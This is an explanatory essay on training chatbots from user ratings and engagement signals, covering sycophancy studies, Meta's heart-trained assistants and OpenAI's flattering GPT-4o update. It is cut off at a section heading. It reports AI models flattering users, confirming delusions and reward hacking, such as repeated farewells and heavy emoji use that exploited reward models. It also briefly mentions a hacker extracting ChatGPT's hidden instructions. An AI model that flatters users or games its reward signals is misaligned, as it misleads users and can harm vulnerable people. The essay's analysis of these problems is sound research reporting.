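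Δw = θ(1 − θ)(q_H − q_L)² / (k − pk²)

Here θ is the share of freelancers who are good, q_H and q_L are the chances that a good and a poor freelancer do a job well, k is the share of jobs done badly, and p is the share of employers who report bad work honestly. Suppose half of freelancers are good, and that good ones succeed 80% of the time and poor ones 20%. If a successful job is worth 1, a bad rating costs the freelancer 0.36 when all employers are honest and 0.18 when hardly any are. If employers' values of c are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the market settles with about 43% of employers reporting bad work honestly when b is 0.1, and about 11% when b is 0.02.

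The model shows how ratings can settle too high, but it fits less well with the researchers' explanation for why ratings keep rising, which is that a given score does more damage as the average goes up. In the basic model, the damage from a bad rating shrinks as fewer employers are honest, because a good rating is then weaker evidence about the freelancer. The explanation makes more sense on a scale with several steps, where four stars is a respectable score when the average is 3.74 but a bad one when it is 4.85.

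A policy change allowed the researchers to test the idea that employers want to avoid doing harm. In March 2015, the site began showing each freelancer's average private rating on their public profile. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that freelancers couldn't tell who had given which. Private ratings began to rise immediately, although the written comments hardly changed. The initial effect was modest, about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale, relative to what the comments predicted. Fear of retaliation can't easily explain the rise, since employers were still almost anonymous. Many of them apparently did not want to damage a stranger's prospects, though freelancers may also have started asking for good ratings. In the 2022 published version of the paper, Filippas and colleagues describe these only as "likely causes".

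Nobody loses work when a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, so users have less reason to be lenient. People who regard an assistant as a friend may still hesitate, though this is a guess. Companies still face the same difficulty in interpreting a trend, because a rising share of thumbs-up could mean better answers or more lenient raters. Asking users to choose between two answers avoids part of the problem, since even a very lenient rater has to pick one.

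### What a thumbs-up on Claude tracks

Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, looked for conversations in which Claude might undermine a user's ability to see their situation accurately and act on their own values. They call this disempowerment potential, and it takes three forms. The user may form false beliefs about reality. The user may leave moral judgments to Claude, for example by asking whether their partner is a bad person. Or the user may hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write in a message ending a relationship. The researchers say "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user went on to believe or do.

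Claude models graded each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe form was distortion of reality, such as confirming a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

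To learn what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analyzed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three forms, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

The pattern changed when the transcript showed that harm had probably occurred. Some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me". The share of thumbs-up was much lower than average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted moral judgments that were not their own. But the share was above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it.

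This suggests that users mark down harmful answers once they recognize the harm. But the contrast is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified harm by looking for expressions of regret, and someone who has just expressed regret is likely to press thumbs-down.

The finding that users approve of disempowering conversations also has limits. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked some useful information in it and been indifferent to the flattery. Nobody rated an alternative answer to the same message, so people who talk to Claude about personal troubles may be generous raters whatever it replies. Sharma and colleagues found similar patterns within each subject area, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The AI grades were also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level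 scale a "mild" conversation could still be graded "moderate".

A change in who rates can look like a change in the assistant. In the same ratings, the share of conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Claude may have become worse in this respect, or users may have become more willing to confide in it. But Sharma and colleagues point out that as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them. Emotional conversations would then make up more of the rated sample even if they had not become more common.

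A reward model's scores need not match users' preferences. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, had Claude produce 32 answers to each, and looked at which answers the reward model scored highest. Selecting the high-scoring answers made disempowering replies neither much more common, as the thumbs data might suggest, nor much rarer.

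### Experiments with flattering advice

The Claude data lack ratings of different replies to the same kind of problem, but experiments can provide them. Several have examined sycophancy, telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or agreed with the forum. In the third experiment, participants described a real conflict from their own past and discussed it for eight turns with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot.

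| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply supposedly from a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, in a live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants who received sycophantic replies rated them about 9–15% higher for quality than other participants rated non-sycophantic replies. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to come back with similar questions, both in the live chat and in the experiment that varied the tone. The 13% is a difference in average answers of 0.6 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, not an increase in the number of people who would return. Nobody checked whether participants did return.

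The effect on willingness to make amends was smallest in the live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, but it still showed in participants' letters to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received non-sycophantic replies, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones. Many participants described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they do not seem to have knowingly chosen flattery over honest advice.

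These experiments can't show whether people liked the flattery or disliked the criticism, because the non-sycophantic replies expressed disapproval of what the participant had done. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, having found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

Two members of the same team helped run later studies that did include a neutral chatbot, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In one study, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without knowing which was which. Asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best and was the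 easiest to talk to. In a separate comparison, people rated the sycophantic chatbot higher than the neutral one for emotional support, but their ratings of the information the two gave did not differ significantly. Their approval therefore seems to have measured how well the chatbot made them feel understood, which has some value but is different from giving good advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week study with 1,364 participants, who either discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day or used no chatbot. Participants with a sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than participants with a neutral one did. They also became less satisfied with their social lives, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference was small, and they spent no less time with other people. But a user who rated each conversation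 as it ended could not have reported a change that emerged over three weeks.

Some harms don't appear when a sycophantic chatbot is compared with a neutral one. In an additional study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blame differs from willingness to apologize. But it raises the possibility that part of the gap in their experiments came from the benefits of hearing criticism.

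Adding more flattery may not keep raising ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used instructions to turn one model into an "objective" assistant and two sycophantic ones, and kept a baseline with no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a different answer, the objective assistant was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then either discussed policy questions with one of the assistants or used it to improve an email.

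Participants found the objective assistant less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, even though it was instructed to remain respectful. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline. The baseline was already fairly agreeable, siding with the user's stated opinion 71.7% of the time in one test, so more flattery may have had little room to raise ratings. With only about 50 people per assistant, each study could also have missed a small preference for extra flattery. Training can amplify small preferences, so the lack of a significant difference is only limited reassurance.

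The ratings were a poor measure of how useful the assistants had been. Neither the quality of participants' final emails nor how often people changed their minds about policy differed significantly between the four assistants. People can also like advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that people preferred the AI's advice to human advice, but that neither changed their behaviour when real rewards were at stake.

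Sycophantic advice can improve decisions in some respects. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether it pushes people further in the direction they already lean. Across 30 kinds of decision and 1,500 participants, AI advice was sycophantic, yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users partly discount the flattery and still pick up useful information. A user might therefore give a sycophantic answer a thumbs-up because it was agreeable or because it was useful, and the rating doesn't show which.

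### What users know that annotators don't

Paid annotators are still not a better source in general, because they have to guess what the user was trying to do. A tenant who asks for help with a letter to a landlord knows whether the letter describes the actual leak, mentions the promise the landlord made in March and sounds like something they would send. An annotator could judge only whether it is a good letter about a leak. Users also make requests that the people writing annotation guidelines would not have anticipated. For these reasons, Han and colleagues wanted to learn from users' reactions.

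Complaints are especially useful, as OpenAI found with its thumbs-down data, because few people have a motive to complain about an answer that is both correct and welcome. But people may also complain about a correct answer they didn't want. Participants in Naveed and Fain's study marked down the most accurate assistant, so a company that treated every low rating as a fault would sometimes train its assistant to be less honest. Reading the user's next message may help to separate complaints about errors from complaints about unwelcome answers. A user who writes "That function doesn't exist" has identified an error that someone can check, unlike one who writes "you're being negative". The marketplace research offers some support for using words as well as scores, since employers' written comments inflated much less than their star ratings.

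Meta's success in predicting hearts shows that users don't react at random, but how well their reactions indicate quality probably depends on the subject. A programmer can run code within a minute and discover that it fails, so they often know the result before they rate the answer. Even then, they may miss a security flaw, as voters on Stack Overflow often did. Someone who asks whether to leave their job has to rate the advice long before they could know whether it was good. Much of Claude's use is closer to the programming example. But Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential most often in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, which are closer to the job example, and a user's immediate approval is a weaker guide to whether those answers helped.

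## What happened when companies trained on hearts and thumbs

Misleading ratings do limited damage if a company only reads them, but if it trains on them, each update makes the assistant more likely to write whatever earned high ratings. Meta and OpenAI have both described training on users' ratings. Meta published detailed results from a controlled experiment. OpenAI has published fewer figures, but its statements and its employees' accounts show how it weighed users' approval against its own testers' doubts.

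### Meta's three assistants

Han and colleagues trained three assistants from a version of Meta's Llama 3 that could already follow instructions. The training rewarded all three for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), using reward models that had learned from annotators' judgments. The assistants differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, which was zero for the baseline, 0.1 for a "moderate" assistant and 0.3 for an "aggressive" one.

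The reward model predicted hearts fairly well. About 85% of the time, it scored an answer that had received a heart above one that had not. But it was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only the assistant's tone and style.

They then randomly assigned Meta AI users to one of the three assistants, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table shows the number of hearts from this live test and the scores for helpfulness and safety on fixed sets of prompts.

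| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers | About 1,000 | About 1,097 (+9.7%) | About 1,280 (+28%) |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to prompts that test safety | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

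Hearts became more common but remained rare. The aggressive assistant received 28 more per 100,000 answers than the baseline. Han and colleagues calculate that the true increase was between 19% and 37% for the aggressive assistant and between 0.7% and 19% for the moderate one. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The moderate assistant's increase could therefore be due to chance.

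Han and colleagues report that helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the moderate assistant and 16% for the aggressive one, but percentages mean little on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The helpfulness model was trained on pairs of answers using a form of the Bradley–Terry formula, which Arena also uses for its rankings. If the published scores are on the scale the model learned, the aggressive assistant's gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time. For the moderate assistant, the figure is 52%. By this estimate, the aggressive assistant was noticeably worse than the baseline, but many of its answers were still as good.

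Friendliness may not have made the answers less helpful. Han and colleagues generally found that hearts and helpfulness went together, while hearts and safety conflicted. They attribute the decline in helpfulness to a fixed training budget, since effort spent on earning hearts could not go toward helpfulness. This resembles the multitask problem.

The most visible change was in tone, with answers becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat. Answers did not get longer, because the team had checked beforehand that the reward model did not strongly favour length, a preference that training can easily exploit.

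### Goodbyes that earned hearts

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Users often left hearts at the end of a conversation they had enjoyed, so farewells were a sign of their satisfaction rather than its cause. The reward model learned the association anyway, and the assistants learned to say goodbye more often.

One assistant answered a user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat and wishing them a wonderful day. In another conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive assistant said goodbye every time. These goodbyes happened most often when a prompt was unclear.

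These farewells can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. If a message with "bye" gets twice the average number of hearts, raising the share of such messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the total by about 2%, but Meta observed a 28% increase. Closing messages without the word may have contributed more, but the change in tone probably accounts for much of the rest. A developer who removed every unnecessary goodbye would still have an assistant whose personality had changed to attract hearts.

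The moderate assistant's share of messages with "bye" nearly tripled, though Han and colleagues saw no repeated goodbyes from it and describe it as free of visible reward hacking. Its increase in hearts was about a third of the aggressive assistant's, and its increase in farewells was about three-fifths. It lost much less helpfulness than the aggressive assistant and refused slightly fewer acceptable requests than the baseline. Both assistants ended their answers with a follow-up question, such as an offer of more help, about half as often as the baseline. Some users may find those questions tiresome, but an assistant that asks fewer may miss what someone needs.

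Training on approval can produce an assistant that says goodbye instead of trying to keep people talking, depending on when users give their approval. Han and colleagues suspected that the farewells could reduce engagement in the long run. They had chosen hearts partly because users who left hearts were more likely to return, but they do not report whether users of the two heart-trained assistants returned more often than users of the baseline.

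Training on the reward model may also have made its predictions less reliable. For ten assistants that Meta had not trained on hearts, its average predictions correlated at 0.95 with live results. For the two that Meta had trained on hearts, it ranked them correctly but predicted increases of about 18% and 33%, when the actual increases were 9.7% and 28%. Such overestimates would be expected if the assistants had learned to score well on that particular reward model. However, both predictions are within the live test's margin of error, so the gap could be due to chance.

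Annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt, which makes it fairly clear what they are judging. A heart belongs to a single answer, and the user may have left it because of something earlier in the conversation. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues took a public set of paired answers, discarded one answer from each pair at random and trained a reward model on the rest. It was only about 3% less accurate at predicting which answer people preferred than a model trained on complete pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. Reactions to single answers can therefore be nearly as informative as comparisons. But every answer in this test had a label, whereas users choose which answers to heart, and they heart very few.

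Han and colleagues found that trying several weights effectively limited the hacking. They also suggest counting predicted hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness, so that goodbyes would earn no reward when the user hasn't finished.

### How OpenAI came to release a flattering update

OpenAI made a similar change to a product that hundreds of millions of people used. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's main model since May 2024, and by the following spring OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. For each update, developers tested many small changes separately and then combined them.

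In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the April 2025 release for the New York Times. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told them that in early 2023 OpenAI had begun to track how often people used the product, which was controversial at the time. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure.

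Engineers prepared many versions of the update and selected a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, a version called HH stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily. The reporters do not say how much more likely. In their account, OpenAI used return visits to help choose between finished versions, and they do not say that it also trained HH on them.

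Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH in what the company calls a "vibe check". One member told the reporters that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's account is similar but makes the warning sound less clear. OpenAI says some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed sycophancy informally without recording it as a test result. The accounts agree about the decision. The automated tests and A/B tests had gone well, but people who had used the model at length had doubts. OpenAI released the update because users had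 liked it, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about absurd praise. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged more serious faults, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. On Sunday night the company changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

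The public reaction may have differed so much from the A/B tests because one flattering answer can be pleasant, while a week of them becomes annoying or suspicious. This would fit OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, in which the company admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical. OpenAI has not published evidence that the average user disliked HH. The A/B tests may have measured approval correctly, in which case OpenAI's mistake was to treat approval as sufficient reason for release.

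The company had no release test for sycophancy, although Fortune noted at the time that OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour barred the assistant from flattering users. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing earlier that April. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to look for sycophancy. The tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users rather than excessive flattery of ordinary ones. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process.

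### Training on head-to-head choices

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, described how users' preferences had influenced GPT-4o long before the April update. Low (2025) reproduced the article in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

According to people involved in the training, ChatGPT prompted users to choose between two answers millions of times a day, and developers used the choices to train the model. Staff called this LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". One person said the company trained a language model to match users' preferences, after which developers could "max out the score". Meta used the same general method, with hearts instead of choices.

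Before GPT-4o's release, versions that relied heavily on these choices did little better than others on internal tests of science and reasoning. But when OpenAI entered one anonymously on Arena, voters liked it far more than the company had expected. Training had evidently improved something that voters noticed and the internal tests did not measure. Voters may have been responding partly to flattery, but clearer or better-organized answers would also have won votes without improving a science score.

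OpenAI staff credited the model with large increases in daily users, which one of its developers called a "'wow' bump". The article gives no figures, and a new model differs from the old one in many ways, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from training on choices. The model's success encouraged engineers to keep using these signals in later updates, although some employees had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

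Asking users to choose between answers offers no protection when they prefer the flattering one, as many participants did in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment.

### Why the update flattered people

OpenAI first blamed the April update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. Four days after the rollback began, it said it believed several changes had combined to cause the problem. These included changes to how the model used feedback, its memory of users and the freshness of its data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it generally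 did so.

Changes that are harmless on their own can be harmful in combination. Suppose the main reward is 0.10 higher for a frank answer than for a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance by 0.04 towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer ahead by 0.06, and any two leave it ahead by 0.02, but all three put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02. If each change were tested on its own, the frank answer would still win. Removing any one of the three would restore its lead, so it would be misleading to call one of them the cause.

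Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler account, in which teams examined HH and concluded they had put too much weight on conversations users liked. Another possible influence is the hidden instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. Fortune (2025) reported a claim by a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator, who had apparently extracted the update's instructions. They told the model to "try to match the user's vibe". OpenAI evidently thought instructions could affect the behaviour, since it changed them on the Sunday night, before restoring the older model. But this doesn't show that the original instructions caused the behaviour.

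OpenAI has not published a comparison between HH and an otherwise identical model trained without the thumbs reward. Meta's experiment is stronger causal evidence because its three assistants differed only in the weight on hearts. It shows that rewarding approval can by itself change an assistant's personality. The thumbs reward probably contributed to GPT-4o's flattery too, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

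### After the rollback

A company can restore an earlier version of a model, but that version may have the same fault. OpenAI replaced HH with its March update, GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to go back further because GG had improved the model's performance in mathematics, science and coding. The same weights held both the improvements and the flattery, so the company could not remove only the flattery without more training.

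People began reporting disturbing experiences with ChatGPT before HH existed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Some doctors say chatbots can trigger or worsen such crises by confirming what vulnerable people already believe. OpenAI and others reply that it is not yet clear how far AI caused the illnesses or whether these people would have become ill anyway.

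Counting cases cannot settle this without a figure for how often similar crises occur among people who don't use chatbots. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. But it made that estimate after GPT-5, a less agreeable model, had replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, and the figure may include people who were already ill. It shows how many vulnerable people a small change in behaviour could reach, but it doesn't measure how many people GPT-4o harmed.

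Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Many users nevertheless found GPT-5 cold. OpenAI had planned to withdraw GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5, but after protests it restored the older model for paying customers within days.

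In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", an internal alert about competition. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In it, Turley warned that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. People often do return for that reason, but HH attracted more daily visits even though the company's own testers found it sycophantic. OpenAI therefore could not tell from daily user numbers alone whether people were returning because ChatGPT was useful. Some contributors work harder as they get close to a badge, but the available accounts cannot show whether OpenAI's staff did the same as they approached the 5% goal. Part of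 the reason is that pressure from Google increased over the same weeks.

In early December, Altman declared a more urgent "code red" and told staff to pause side projects and improve ChatGPT. According to Schechner and colleagues, Altman called in his memo for "better use of user signals" and said, for example, that OpenAI should top rankings such as Arena. They report that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this kind of training and could now benefit from it. OpenAI had already adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. A spokeswoman said the company balanced feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, which allowed it to make ChatGPT warmer without making it too agreeable.

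OpenAI therefore reduced the influence of user feedback but kept using it. That is defensible, since Meta's moderate assistant also gained hearts with only modest drawbacks. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI found a similarly mild setting, because it has not published the weight it gives user signals or the effect of changing it.

### The end of GPT-4o

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said this was because newer models now offered what people had liked about GPT-4o and only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. OpenAI let business and education customers keep using it in their customized assistants until 3 April.

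A Wall Street Journal article on the partner site To Vima gave a further reason, citing people briefed on the decision. The article reported that officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm. The previous October, Altman had publicly described GPT-4o as a model that some users loved and that was causing others harm they did not want.

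The 0.1% figure understates how many people liked the model. Only customers paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Even so, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that it had about 100,000 daily users, and To Vima suggested there could be several times as many.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the decision. Others tried to build copies of GPT-4o through the service OpenAI still offered to developers. One user credited the model with preventing a suicide attempt and helping to repair a relationship with their parents. A former family therapist said it had made them feel understood and more confident. The campaigners' *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* rejects the description of GPT-4o as "excessively flattering" and says people relied on it for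 professional, creative and clinical stability.

These accounts deserve as much attention as the reports of harm, but neither proves that GPT-4o was the cause. People who felt helped by it might have found help elsewhere, and some of those who became ill might have become ill without it. The protests also show why approval is hard to interpret. A user who says a model understands them may have received real support or been misled, and a thumbs-up would look the same in both cases.

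OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier style and adjust the assistant's warmth and enthusiasm. These settings give each person some control over the assistant's manner, instead of training every user's assistant towards what raters reward. A warmth setting needn't make an assistant less accurate, although it could if the model's warmth is hard to separate from its tendency to agree with users.

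### What the lawsuits allege

The public may learn more about these decisions, largely through the courts. Early in 2026, a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. Lawyers and support groups argue that the company put engagement ahead of safety. Similar cases followed, and by October 2026 OpenAI faced dozens of private suits, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

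In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and Altman of promoting ChatGPT while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). According to PPC Land, the state supports its argument that ChatGPT is unreliable by quoting OpenAI's apology, in which the company admitted that GPT-4o had become overly supportive.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. They also present sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI tried to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. OpenAI responded that it had built industry-leading protections for different age groups and that no system could be perfect.

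The allegation of deliberate manipulation goes further than what OpenAI or its employees have described. The company says it drifted into sycophancy by misjudging a set of changes. Employees add that colleagues had raised concerns but that good metrics outweighed them. This suggests that at least some people knew of the risk, but it does not show that anyone set out to build a flattering assistant. A model can become flattering without such a plan, just as Meta's assistants began saying goodbye too often without being asked to.

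Internal documents could help settle the question. In June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a group of states, according to a source quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The subpoena covers records on user engagement and retention, among other subjects. The records might show how much HH increased daily visits and what executives knew when they released it. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families' cases were before a San Francisco court, which had not yet decided whether OpenAI can be held liable.

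## Training on return visits, conversation length and edits kept

Few users press a heart or a thumb, but all of them leave a record of whether they replied, accepted an answer or asked for another, and came back the next day. A company can collect these implicit signals from every conversation without asking for ratings. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Chai, an app where people talk to AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. Chai requests ratings for only 5% of its chatbots' messages, and 84% of the ratings it gets are the maximum four stars, but it knows for every message whether the user replied.

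Return visits are the hardest of these signals to train on, partly because they come so late. To find out how many people still use a chatbot after 30 days, Chai has to keep the same users on the same version for 30 days. Returns also have many causes, so nobody can trace one to a single answer. Suppose a student gets 40 answers in a week and comes back the following Monday. One of the answers may have been excellent, or the student may have another essay due. Training has to make particular answers more or less likely, and giving all 40 the same credit would mostly reward answers that had no effect on the return. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people on sites such as Pinterest, have the same problem. Pinterest's *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes rewards for deeper engagement within a session and leaves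 return visits to future work.

Conversation length is available sooner but is ambiguous. Someone with a broken printer might send two messages if the first suggestion works and ten if the first four fail. Ten messages could also come from someone enjoying a story, or from someone lonely who finds it hard to stop. OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." The company says it looks instead at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, but the flattering version of GPT-4o had raised daily returns too.

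### Rewarding replies on Chai

Irvine and colleagues, most of whom worked at Chai, took GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, and trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model on users' past conversations, without paying anyone to label them. A chatbot message counted as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. With K set to 2, the last two chatbot messages in every conversation counted as not engaging and all earlier ones as engaging.

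Chai's users can press a button to replace a message they dislike, so a second reward model was trained with every message they left alone counted as a success. For a third model, a message counted as a success only if the user also continued the conversation.

At each turn the chatbot wrote four candidate messages, and the app showed the user the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot's weights stayed the same. The researchers gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared the results with those from a chatbot that had no reward model.

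| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of messages replaced | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not replace the message | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward for continuing a conversation increased conversation length the most but improved retention the least. It isn't clear why, because the rate at which users replaced messages fell by about the same amount in all three groups. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, so the difference between the other two rewards could easily be chance, but the reward for continuing is further behind. The percentages are relative, so if 10% of users would have been active on day 30 without a reward model, the best version would have raised that to 13%.

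Avoiding bad messages may matter more for engagement than producing outstanding ones. When the researchers trained reward models on star ratings instead, a model that predicted whether a message would get at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one that predicted the full four stars had no clear effect. Users' clicks on the replacement button similarly identify messages they disliked.

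Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. Adding one second of delay before each message shortened conversations by 3%, and two seconds by 6%. A company that changed its model and its servers in the same week could easily attribute a change in conversation length to the wrong one.

Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves. This assumption is reasonable for an entertainment app, but they did not measure whether users were glad to have spent the extra time.

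### Meta's chat characters

Meta later used similar signals for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the underlying model, eight of which Meta released after the public launch in July 2024. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two answers. The team also tried five signals from users, including whether they replied within ten minutes, but found them noisy even after extensive filtering. It used only two, replies and thumbs-up, to help select training examples.

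Meta tested each released version against the previous one for a week. Seven of the eight versions increased both the number of days on which people used the characters and the amount of use among those who did. The largest gains were 8.8% in days of use and 19.4% in amount of use.

Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on public users' conversations rated version 12's answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, far above the usual range, while one trained on conversations with Meta's own testers did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of days people used it barely changed and the amount of use fell by 2.9%. Version 12 also used far more emojis. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

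The live test detected this failure because it measured engagement directly, but it could not have detected a version that increased engagement by making people worse off.

### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

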